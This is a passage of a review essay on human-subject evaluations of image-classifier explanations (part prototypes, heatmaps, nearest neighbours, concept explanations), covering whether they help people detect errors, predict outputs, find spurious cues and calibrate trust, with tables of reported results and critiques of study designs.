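The tree structure apparently didn't cause the difficulty, since participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree correctly. In another version of the one-prediction task, participants named the first step in ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with. Their accuracy was 52.8%, still not significantly better than chance.

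The methods also differed in more than the form of the explanation. Each had its own classifier, so the predictions differed too. ProtoPNet users rated every match as they went along and spent an average of 13.6 minutes on the study, while GradCAM users spent 6.9. Rating the matches may have made ProtoPNet users look harder for flaws, which would help in the first task. Adapting the screen to each method was sensible, since a standard screen would have suited some methods better than others, but it means the scores compare combinations of classifier, display and instructions.

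### Whether the matching parts look alike

The participants' similarity ratings test a basic assumption of part prototypes, that people see the similarities that the classifier computes. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the classifier's similarity scores was 0.06, so people were hardly more likely to see a close match when the classifier scored it as one.

This correlation may exaggerate the disagreement. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example in which all of ProtoTree's scores lie between 0.960 and 0.993. If most scores were this close together, they would correlate weakly with human ratings even if people broadly agreed that the matches were good. In that example, though, the patches look quite unlike the regions they are matched with.

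For ProtoPNet, the evidence of a gap is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, where a negative value would indicate agreement, but neither is significant. The p-values (0.49 and 0.12) fit a sample of only ten data points, perhaps one for each of a species' ten prototypes. With so few points, a correlation must reach about 0.65 in size to be significant, so the second result is compatible with moderate agreement.

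Other evidence also suggests that a model's similarity scores can differ from human judgments of similarity. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, review an experiment in which image compression, or noise too faint for people to see, drastically lowered ProtoPNet's similarity scores, even though the bird would have looked exactly the same to a person.

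"This looks like that" implies both that the label depends on the computed match and that a person would see the resemblance. The label does depend on the match, by design, but people often don't see the resemblance, so an unconvincing match is not a reliable sign of an error. The birdwatcher may think a patch of breast looks nothing like the sparrow's whether the label is right or wrong.

### Objections to the questions

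Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE was a poor test of part prototypes. They object that it covered only two such classifiers and one image dataset, and that it relied on rating scales, which people use inconsistently. They also object that it marked the patches with rectangles, because a rectangle can include parts of the bird even when the classifier matched only the background.

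Their main complaint is that HIVE split the prototypes by species and hid the similarity scores, although the classifier combines scores from all its prototypes. This objection is fair for testing whether people can follow the calculation, but it matters less for testing whether the patches help people spot errors, since people who can see the scores may rely on them and ignore the pictures.

Davoodi and colleagues then ran three tests of their own, with participants who had passed a qualifying test. They used photographs of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. They replaced the rectangles with outlines of the area that had actually produced a high score.

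In the first test, people judged whether a patch showed a relevant, identifying part of the subject. In the second, they judged whether the patch and the matching region of a new photograph showed the same thing. In the third, they saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes for a photograph and guessed which class the classifier had chosen. The table combines the results for all three collections. TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, SPARROW and ProtoPool are later variations on ProtoPNet.

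| Classifier | Patch judged a good part | Patch judged similar to the matching region | Classifier's choice guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The second test supports HIVE's finding of a similarity gap, even though its questions were different. People saw a resemblance in fewer than half of the pairs with every classifier, and these pairs involved the prototypes that mattered most to the prediction. The figures may be a little low, because participants looked at two pairs at a time, and the instructions could lead them to pick only the better one when both were acceptable. (They did have the option to choose both.)

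Davoodi and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the gap. A classifier only needs to place a photograph closer to the prototypes of the right class than to those of any other class, even if none of them is a close match. On the seven groups of animals, a version of TesNet with one prototype per group was right about 88% of the time, although its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

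The high scores in the third test are much less impressive than they look. Each prototype came with a number for its class and a confidence value, and the researchers explained in the instructions that the classifier's choice depends on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. A participant could therefore pick the number that appeared most often near the top without looking at the pictures. The researchers had also removed photographs that the classifier would have classified differently using only the top ten prototypes. On birds, ProtoPool kept only 12% of its decisions with ten prototypes, so the test of this classifier covered a small and unusually favourable sample.

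They left ProtoTree out of this test, partly on the grounds that Kim and colleagues had found its tree structure interpretable. But HIVE's participants understood the practice tree, and could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones when they used ProtoTree itself.

### Detecting errors and recognising the chosen class

More recent methods add prototypes to an existing classifier. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) starts from the features that an ordinary network computes for each cell of its grid. It trains a matrix U that mixes these features into new ones, so that where one new feature is strong, the others are close to zero. For each new feature, EPIC shows the five training images in which that feature is strongest and marks the relevant parts with boxes. Multiplying the network's final weights by the inverse of U cancels the change, so the predictions stay the same.

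The researchers ran two user studies, with 60 participants for each image collection. The first tested error detection the same way as HIVE's one-prediction task.

| Explanation | Images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% | 0.22 |
| EPIC | Birds | 61.1% | 70.6% | −0.26 |
| InfoDisent | ImageNet | 60.2% | 44.7% | 0.39 |
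| InfoDisent | Birds | 80.7% | 57.3% | 0.68 |

On birds, people who saw EPIC's explanations believed wrong predictions more often than right ones. The gap is roughly 2.5 to 3.5 standard errors, depending on how many answers each figure represents, so it is probably not due to chance. Borycki and colleagues emphasise that participants trusted the correct predictions and say that users had difficulty with the incorrect ones. This understates the bird result, because people would have judged better by guessing at random. InfoDisent, an earlier method that replaces the network's final layer and so changes some predictions, did better on both collections.

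In the second study, participants saw explanations for the classifier's two most probable classes and had to pick the one it had chosen. With EPIC, they were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on birds, both significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the explanations contain some information about the classifier's preference, but it doesn't show whether that preference is correct.

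Borycki and colleagues list results for other methods on birds. Most of these results seem to come from earlier papers, and therefore from different participants. ProtoPNet scored 51.5%, PIP-Net 60.0%, ProtoConcepts 62.1%, InfoDisent 64.7% and LucidPPN 67.9%. ProtoPNet's score is close to chance, but participants in the test by Davoodi and colleagues identified its choice 96% of the time. Class numbers and confidence values probably explain much of this difference.

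Nauta and Seifert had suggested that prototypes would be easier to understand if each came with several patches instead of one. PIP-Net and ProtoConcepts both do this, and their scores fit the suggestion. But EPIC also shows several images for each feature, and it scored only slightly better than ProtoPNet.

In *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to create a different kind of prototype, a picture that strongly activates one feature of the classifier. This allows them to explain a medical classifier, for example, without access to confidential patient images. Because the pictures are artificial, they are not evidence of the images the classifier was trained on.

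Participants in the ProDG study chose which of two explanations better matched an ImageNet photograph, and they were right 73% of the time. The paper compares this with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent. Those two figures match the ones from the 2025 study, where the wrong option was the classifier's second choice. In the ProDG study, the wrong option came from randomly selected classes. If the photograph shows a sparrow, pictures of a bus are much easier to rule out than pictures of another kind of sparrow, so the scores don't show that generated prototypes are better.

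The sample was probably small too. The published average, spread and p-value imply around 60 answers, which would come from about 20 people if each judged three ImageNet photographs. The study did not test whether people could detect errors.

A prototype may also stand for different things in different photographs. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) learns 1,024 visual parts from the features of a modern general-purpose image network, without using class labels, and assigns each region of a photograph to exactly one part. Its classifier is right on 83.2% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 83.4% for the original network, so part-based explanations no longer require much loss of accuracy.

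The learned parts were more consistent across images than those of methods that define parts through language, and the researchers report that a user study confirmed this. In an automatic test that took one part of a bird and searched other photographs for the same part, DisParQ's first result was correct up to 5.9 percentage points more often than that of other methods trained without labels. Consistent parts would help close the similarity gap, but people could still accept a wrong label because the parts match so well, for example when a song sparrow and a Lincoln's sparrow both have a streaked breast.

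### How often researchers test these methods on people

User studies are rare across explainable AI. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study. A keyword search can miss studies mentioned only briefly, so the true share may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for user studies to be common.

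This figure covers all kinds of explanation, and part prototypes may do better than average. Elhadri and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 45 presented methods, five were surveys, and only three analysed existing models. They found no agreement on how to evaluate the explanations, and they report that researchers rarely test them with experts on real tasks because of the cost.

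Automatic measures cost less than user studies. Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 of them, 13 of which were new. Such measures can show, for instance, whether a prototype keeps matching the same part of the bird, but they don't show whether the prototype would help a birdwatcher catch a wrong label. HIVE found almost no relationship between automatic scores for heatmaps and people's confidence in the predictions.

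Small studies can also make prototypes look more useful than they are if they ask an easy question. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people saw prototypes from ten everyday ImageNet classes. According to Nauta and Seifert, they guessed the class correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% of the time with ProtoTree, whose patches often belong to several classes. But they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class. A patch of fur may be enough to show that a set of prototypes represents a dog, but it doesn't help someone decide whether the classifier has named the right breed.

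## Predicting outputs and finding a faulty classifier

Developers have to predict how a classifier will label new photographs and decide whether it is fit for use. Knowing the right label is not enough to predict the classifier's output, since an expert who recognises a song sparrow may not expect the classifier to label it "Lincoln's sparrow".

In a test of simulatability, as in an accept-or-reject task, people can score well just by expecting the classifier to be right. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and a person foresees half of its mistakes. If that person also wrongly expects a mistake in more than about 5.6% of the cases the classifier gets right, they score lower than someone who always expects the right label.

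The explanation can also reveal the answer. If a heatmap always coloured the top of the picture for "wolf" and the bottom for "husky", people could predict every output without learning anything about how the classifier works. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoid this by using the stricter kind of test, in which people learn from explained examples but predict new outputs without explanations. The researchers then divide these participants' accuracy by that of participants who studied the same images and outputs without explanations.

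### What heatmaps teach about outputs

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a particular animal in a photograph. The animal was a cat in half the questions and a horse in the other half. For each of 14 photographs, everyone saw 12 training images that were close to it in feature space. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported one that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap on each training image, but never on the photograph they were judging.

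People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14. Both groups would have done better by answering "yes" every time, though they could not have known this. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, including four that did not contain it. Participants expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right only 42.9% of the time. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing photographs with middling confidence scores, because pilot participants found high-scoring ones easy to predict.

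The heatmaps changed what people noticed. Parts of the animal, such as legs and ears, made up 84% of the features that people with heatmaps mentioned, compared with 55% for the others, who wrote more about backgrounds and colour. This focus may have had drawbacks as well as benefits, because a heatmap cannot mark a general property such as poor lighting. It also shows very little when the network misses an animal, because there is hardly any evidence to highlight.

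Every group had the 12 similar images, so the experiment could not measure how much those images helped. It does show that 12 similar images with known outcomes are not enough to make a network predictable.

Heatmaps were much more useful in some of the experiments by Colin and colleagues, who tested 1,150 people on three pairs of classes. The first network told huskies from wolves mainly by the background, snow or grass. The second told two plant families apart by their leaves, whose shapes lay people could not easily distinguish. The third often confused two species of fox. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and then predicted the network's output for seven new ones. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for some of the methods. The gradient method colours each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would alter the output, and SmoothGrad averages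 such heatmaps over noisy copies of the image.

| Shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control heatmap that ignores the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| GradCAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

SmoothGrad helped significantly with both the dogs and the leaves, GradCAM only with the dogs, and the gradient method only with the leaves. Nothing helped with the foxes, where the network had misclassified half of the images.

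Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when the important regions look alike in both classes, because heatmaps show only location. Foxes' ears, for example, are harder to tell apart than snow and grass. Across methods and datasets, they report a strong correlation between the visual similarity of the highlighted regions and the failure of the heatmaps. The explanation is plausible, but with only three datasets, any other difference between the fox dataset and the other two could produce a similar correlation.

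*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether a good enough heatmap might still help in hard cases, using an ideal one made by hand. Participants had to predict whether a network that detects buses and trains would change its output after the researchers blurred a large part of the photograph. The ideal heatmap marked the vehicle when the network had detected one. When it had not, the heatmap showed random specks to convey that blurring would not change the output.

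People who had this heatmap throughout were right 68.1% of the time, compared with 56.9% for people without one. The difference was not significant, but only 42 people took part, spread over seven displays. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 27, so it doesn't show that ideal heatmaps are useless.

Participants' written answers are more worrying. Five of the six people without heatmaps noticed that a "no" never changed, compared with only an eighth of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM and a third of those with the ideal heatmap. The groups are tiny, but the heatmaps seem to have drawn attention away from a simple pattern in the outputs.

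### Similar images as a guide to the output

The most direct test of nearest neighbours for this purpose is *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), which asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a photograph as baseball. Most of the photographs without baseball showed other sports. Participants judged three blocks of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after each photograph. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbours. These neighbours could come from either class and often came from the wrong one, whereas the researchers in the Bayesian Teaching study chose examples to teach the classifier's answer.

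The researchers found the neighbours on a two-dimensional map of the features. Reducing 4,096 numbers to two distorts some distances, so these may not have been the closest images in the full feature space.

| Average number of outputs predicted correctly, out of 20 | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours added from the second block | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

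The gap of 1.5 photographs in the last block is far too large to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). But the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so people who always named the true class would have scored 14. By trying to guess the classifier's mistakes, participants lost 1.2 points on balance without neighbours and gained 0.3 with them. Judging from the reported test, the score of 14.3 with neighbours is only about 1.6 standard errors above 14, so the neighbours mainly stopped people from guessing badly. Always expecting the right label would be even harder to beat in ordinary use, where this classifier was right more than 90% of the time.

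The neighbours were also on the screen when people made their predictions. Participants did better when more of the neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier would choose, so they may simply have picked the most common class in the row. That is a sensible way to predict an output, but it doesn't show that they had learned how the classifier behaves. A final block without neighbours would have tested whether they had.

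Unexpectedly, showing neighbours made people's own answers about the photographs less accurate. Before each prediction, participants said whether they thought the photograph was about baseball. The group without neighbours was right about 98% of the time throughout. The other group's accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% once neighbours appeared. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the photographs as the classifier did. Some may just have mixed up the two questions. Either way, a display that helps people predict an output can make them worse at judging whether it is correct.

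Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, compared example images with explanations in words. Their study built on HIVE and had 125 participants, who saw a photograph of a scene and had to choose which of four classes a network had predicted. For each class, one group saw ten images that the network had assigned to it. The other three groups saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", each with a weight for or against the class, and ticked the ones they found in the photograph.

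Accuracy was 60.0% with example images and 64.8% with eight concepts; guessing would give 25%. If the groups were equal in size, that gap is about 0.7 standard errors, so it is no evidence that concepts are better. The comparison is also uneven. For concepts, the researchers added up the weights of the concepts each person had ticked and counted the class with the highest total as that person's answer, rather than scoring a class the person had chosen. They also used only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the network's output, so anyone who recognised every concept was bound to score 100%.

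By that measure, the example images did well, and people worked faster with them, taking a median of 11.6 seconds per photograph, compared with 17.4 for eight concepts and 46.2 for 32. But people can match a bedroom to ten other bedrooms without knowing anything about the network. The reported average combines the network's correct and incorrect outputs, so it doesn't show whether the images helped people predict its mistakes.

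### Finding the features that matter

Users can try to work out which features a classifier relies on, rather than predict single outputs. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* with computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. The researchers also made colour and block shape differ between the classes on average, then trained a network and changed one attribute at a time to see what it had learned. Changing the legs, colour or shape shifted the network's output in a consistent direction, while changing the background or posture did not.

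Participants judged whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw 50 ordinary pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's output from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". Sixt and colleagues meant this as a simple baseline for two more elaborate methods. Counterfactual explanations showed how a picture would have to change to move the output towards the other animal. Concept explanations showed groups of pictures in which some internal pattern of the network was strong, with the relevant regions highlighted. The table shows how often people judged each attribute correctly; guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

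| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The sorted pictures did about as well overall as the counterfactuals, and far better than the concepts. Counterfactuals made the colour bias easier to find, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some people took this to mean that the background mattered. If anything, the overall comparison is unfair to the sorted pictures, because the researchers excluded more people from the other two groups. Each group began with 80 people. The researchers removed nine from the group with sorted pictures, 18 from the one with counterfactuals and 21 from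 the one with concepts, because their written answers showed a serious misunderstanding or looked copied.

This is the best result for plain example images in any of these tasks. The images were random samples from the whole range of outputs rather than nearest neighbours, which is probably why they worked. A user can scan from left to right and see the blocks become rounder. Neighbours of a single image would tend to share its shape and colour, so the user could not see how changing either one affects the output.

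Even with the sorted pictures, many people missed the colour bias. Some reasoned that colour couldn't matter because there were blue animals in both classes, but a classifier can rely on a feature that makes one class more likely without guaranteeing it. The researchers had also named the five attributes in advance, whereas a developer with a real classifier would have to think of them.

### Recognising a faulty classifier

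In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the predicted labels and one of three types of heatmap, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. Some classifiers were sound, while others had learned from wrongly labelled photographs, had lost part of their training, or were tested on breeds absent from their training data. One had learned to recognise the background instead of the dog.

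Participants firmly rejected the classifiers that gave obviously wrong labels. The median rating for the one trained on wrong labels was 1 or 2, depending on the heatmap. But participants nearly always gave the labels as their reason, so the heatmaps probably contributed little to their judgments.

With the three heatmaps, the classifier that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, while a sound one got 4, 4 and 3. Adebayo and colleagues stress that people were unsure and that some still recommended the faulty classifier. However, the two-point drop with two of the heatmaps suggests that many people noticed something, and most said the heatmap had not highlighted the part they expected. The study had no group that saw only the labels, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the heatmaps.

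In a related task, Im and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two classifiers. Both were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one had been trained on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled as buses or trains. Participants studied 32 photographs with both classifiers' outputs. They then said which classifier was more likely to be right about each of 12 new photographs, and which one a company should use under each of three sets of priorities.

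People who saw only the outputs were right 67.8% of the time. People who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps scored 80.0% if the heatmaps appeared only on the 32 examples, and 48.9% if they appeared on the new photographs too. With about six people per display, neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ideal heatmap was designed to reveal the answer, but people who saw it on both the examples and the new photographs still scored only 75.6%, apparently because some misread it.

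### Known and unknown cues

Wrong labels are easy to spot when the user knows the right ones. A classifier that relies on a hidden shortcut is harder to detect, because it may label every test photograph correctly. Suppose, as before, that a network has learned to call almost any sparrow on wet grass a Lincoln's sparrow. A developer who suspects this can pick a photograph of a song sparrow on wet grass and check whether the training images behind the prediction also show wet grass. A developer who doesn't suspect it has no reason to pick that photograph or look at the grass.

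Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this difference directly. They added an artificial cue (a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the network switched its prediction to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% for every cue.

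They then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, as in the earlier study, and warned only some of them about possible false cues. One of the explanations was a list of training images ranked by influence functions, Koh and Liang's formula for estimating how much each image affected the network's loss. Another, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "text tag". The table gives the median ratings.

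| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject a faulty classifier, and only when they had been warned. This is right if rejection means a median rating below 3. But with both heatmaps and TCAV, the median was one step lower for the faulty classifier than for the sound one, with or without a warning. People may have partly detected the fault, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show this clearly.

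In signal detection terms, the ranked training images made unwarned people more wary but no more sensitive to the difference between sound and faulty classifiers. These people gave lower ratings than people who saw no explanations, but they rated sound and faulty classifiers equally low. A warning did not change the median ratings.

A separate analysis without users suggests why these images can mislead. When a network relied on a cue, a larger share of the top-ranked training images had the cue, as a developer would hope. But a larger share also belonged to the same class as the input. This made the explanation look more coherent for the faulty network than for the sound one, which could easily reassure someone who didn't know about the cue.

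The developer also has to inspect an input that contains the cue. If the cue occurs in a share q of the images and the developer looks at n of them at random, the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a hospital tag appears on 2% of X-rays, a developer has only a 33% chance of seeing at least one tagged image among 20, and a 64% chance among 50. The developer must then notice the tag and realise that it matters. A blurred background is harder to notice, even for someone who encounters it often.

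The results for huskies and wolves are more encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Nobody told participants about the snow, yet with GradCAM they correctly predicted 82.5% of the outputs. However, the snow was easy to see and separate from the animal. Half of the outputs that participants studied were also wrong, so they could suspect from the labels alone that the classifier was using something other than the animal.

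The studies also used different questions. Sixt and colleagues report that in their pilot studies people called a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 or 4 may therefore come from someone who found the cue and didn't mind it, so the ratings could understate how many people noticed it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes an automatic measure of whether explanations can reveal an unknown cue, and its title suggests that some may. Such a measure avoids the problem with ratings, but it cannot show whether a person would see the difference.

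### Where direct evidence is missing

The poor result for training images ranked by influence does not show that nearest neighbours would also do poorly, because influential images need not resemble the input. Adebayo and colleagues also computed influence on a simplified copy of the network, whose outputs correlated at 0.87 with the original's. None of these experiments gave people nearest neighbours and asked them to find a hidden cue.

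Ordinary neighbours may not do well at this. If most of the Lincoln's sparrows in the training set stand on wet grass, then neighbours from that class will usually show wet grass even if the network ignores it. The user needs to see the network's outputs for pictures that have either the suspected cue or the bird but not both, such as song sparrows on wet grass and Lincoln's sparrows on dry ground. The sorted pictures of Peeky and Stretchy came close to this. Example images can help people find which of several named features a classifier uses, as long as the images vary in those features. Neighbours help a little with predicting single outputs. The only direct evidence on whether training images help people find an unsuspected fault is negative.

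*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten people who work with machine learning, mostly in fields such as health care and recruitment, followed by a survey of 31 model developers. The developers generally preferred to trace a classifier's behaviour to groups of training images instead of single ones. They also wanted tools that let them follow their own hunches while debugging. The study did not test whether such tools would help anyone find a fault.

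A group of training images such as "sparrows on wet grass" might reveal a shortcut that no single neighbour would. To test this, researchers could give developers a sound classifier and a faulty one that are equally accurate, and show each developer either groups of training images, nearest neighbours, random images or the outputs alone. They would then have to ask the developers which classifier is faulty and what it relies on, since rating whether a classifier is fit to sell would not answer either question.

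## Trust, confidence and preference

The birdwatcher with the mislabelled sparrow may like the three pictures of Lincoln's sparrows, report trusting the classifier, accept its label, and still be wrong. Researchers measure preference by showing people two explanations and asking which is better. They measure trust with questionnaires or sliders, and confidence by asking people how sure or comfortable they feel about their own decision. They measure reliance by recording whether people follow the classifier's advice, and can tell whether that reliance was justified if they also count how often people follow right and wrong advice.

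### Choosing the better explanation

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, asked 455 people recruited online which of two explanations better explained a network's prediction. Each question showed the input, the prediction and both explanations. The study compared nearest neighbours, found by cosine distance, with five methods that mark the input itself. These were GradCAM++ (a refinement of GradCAM), gradient saliency maps, and three methods that treat the network as a black box or estimate how much each part of the input contributed (LIME, SHAP and Anchor).

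The inputs were small photographs from CIFAR-10, tweets with a positive or negative tone, spoken keywords and recordings of heartbeats. The table shows how often people chose each explanation when it was one of the two offered. The researchers left out methods they could not easily adapt to a type of input.

| Explanation | Photographs | Tweets | Speech | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
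| GradCAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Saliency map | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |

Every choice has one winner, so the win rates in each column average 50%. GradCAM++ is close to that average on photographs, at 50.8%, but this figure includes heavy losses to nearest neighbours. If it lost to them about as often as the other methods did, it won roughly 61% of its comparisons with the other four methods.

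Nearest neighbours lost only on tweets, where the retrieved examples often seemed unrelated to the input. LIME coloured each word by its sentiment, which people found easy to follow.

Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that their results show what appeals to lay people, not which method is better. They are right to be cautious. Anyone can recognise a ship or an aeroplane, so participants were rating how well an explanation justified an answer they could already check. The researchers also picked the test photographs at random, and the network labelled about 88% of them correctly, so most of the choices concerned correct labels, for which a closely matching training example is rightly reassuring.

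People may even have rated a heatmap lower because it was informative. In the researchers' example, a heatmap highlights the sky in a photograph of an aeroplane. Most people would rather see the aeroplane highlighted, but a developer would want to know that the network relied on the sky.

### Judging one prediction and judging the system

Researchers can ask participants about each prediction ("Is this label correct?") or about the program after the whole session ("Do you trust this program?"). Psychologists call these item-level and system-level judgements, and explanations may affect one without affecting the other.

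*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) collected both kinds of judgement in two experiments with 349 people. The network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. The researchers compared people who saw the nearest neighbours of each digit with people who did not.

In both experiments, nearest neighbours made the network's mistakes look more correct. People may have found the mistakes more understandable after seeing, for example, a real 7 that looked much like the misread 1.

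Once the error share rose above 4%, people trusted the network less and considered it less correct and less reasonable. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, reported the same pattern from three studies with error shares between 3% and 60%. Trust began to fall at about 3%. People who saw neighbours still recognised the mistakes but considered them less incorrect. Seeing neighbours did not improve trust. The two papers share three authors, a method and a set of digits, so they are better read as one line of work than as independent confirmations.

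Simple arithmetic may explain why neighbours changed the item ratings but not trust. Suppose that people's opinion of the system is just the average of their item ratings. If neighbours add 0.2 points to the rating of each wrong label (an invented figure), they raise this average by

0.2 × error share,

which is 0.008 points when 4% of labels are wrong and 0.12 points when 60% are. Replacing a right label with a wrong one, by contrast, might lower that item's rating by two or three points on a five-point scale. Every ten percentage points of additional errors would then lower the average by 0.2 to 0.3.

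Calibrated trust falls as errors increase, but a questionnaire score has no natural unit, so it can't show whether trust fell by the right amount. The result also differs from that of the QuickDraw study, in which examples of the intended object improved people's opinion of a program that had failed to recognise their drawing.

### Digits that people cannot read

Everyone in the MNIST studies could read the digits, so they needed little help to spot mistakes. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, repeated the task with digits in the Kannada script, which their English-speaking participants did not know. Each of the 96 participants judged 21 familiar and 21 Kannada digits, of which 43% had wrong labels. They saw a standard image of each digit before they started and three nearest neighbours with every prediction.

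| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of neighbours, right labels (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of neighbours, wrong labels (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The first two rows leave out neutral answers. For Kannada digits, they correspond to a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.7, meaning that people could tell right labels from wrong ones to some extent but were much too ready to accept labels as right.

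The helpfulness ratings are a poor measure of whether the neighbours helped. People rated neighbours most helpful for familiar digits with correct labels, where they needed the least help. They rated the neighbours of mislabelled Kannada digits at 3.71, above the middle of the scale, although they missed more than half of those errors. Ford and Keane suggest that people call an explanation helpful when the task feels easy.

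Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two scripts. People missed many more errors in Kannada, but they also doubted more of the correct labels, so the average ratings of correctness over all 21 items were similar, at about 3.7 for familiar digits and 3.8 for Kannada. If trust follows the average impression of correctness, we would expect it to change little, even though people were far worse at judging the Kannada labels.

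Ford and Keane conclude that examples helped people judge correct Kannada labels but not wrong ones. The experiment can't establish either point, because every participant saw examples. It shows only that three nearest neighbours are not enough to make a novice good at catching errors. In their later study, they tried to fix this with typical examples, which show a novice what the predicted digit should look like.

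### Deciding whether to follow advice

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, measured decisions as well as feelings. They asked 33 employees of a US national laboratory to imagine that they were assistant botanists. A classifier named the species of a leaf, choosing from ten, and participants decided whether to follow its recommendation. They then learned whether it had been right. The researchers defined

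appropriate trust = (right recommendations followed + wrong recommendations not followed) ÷ all recommendations.

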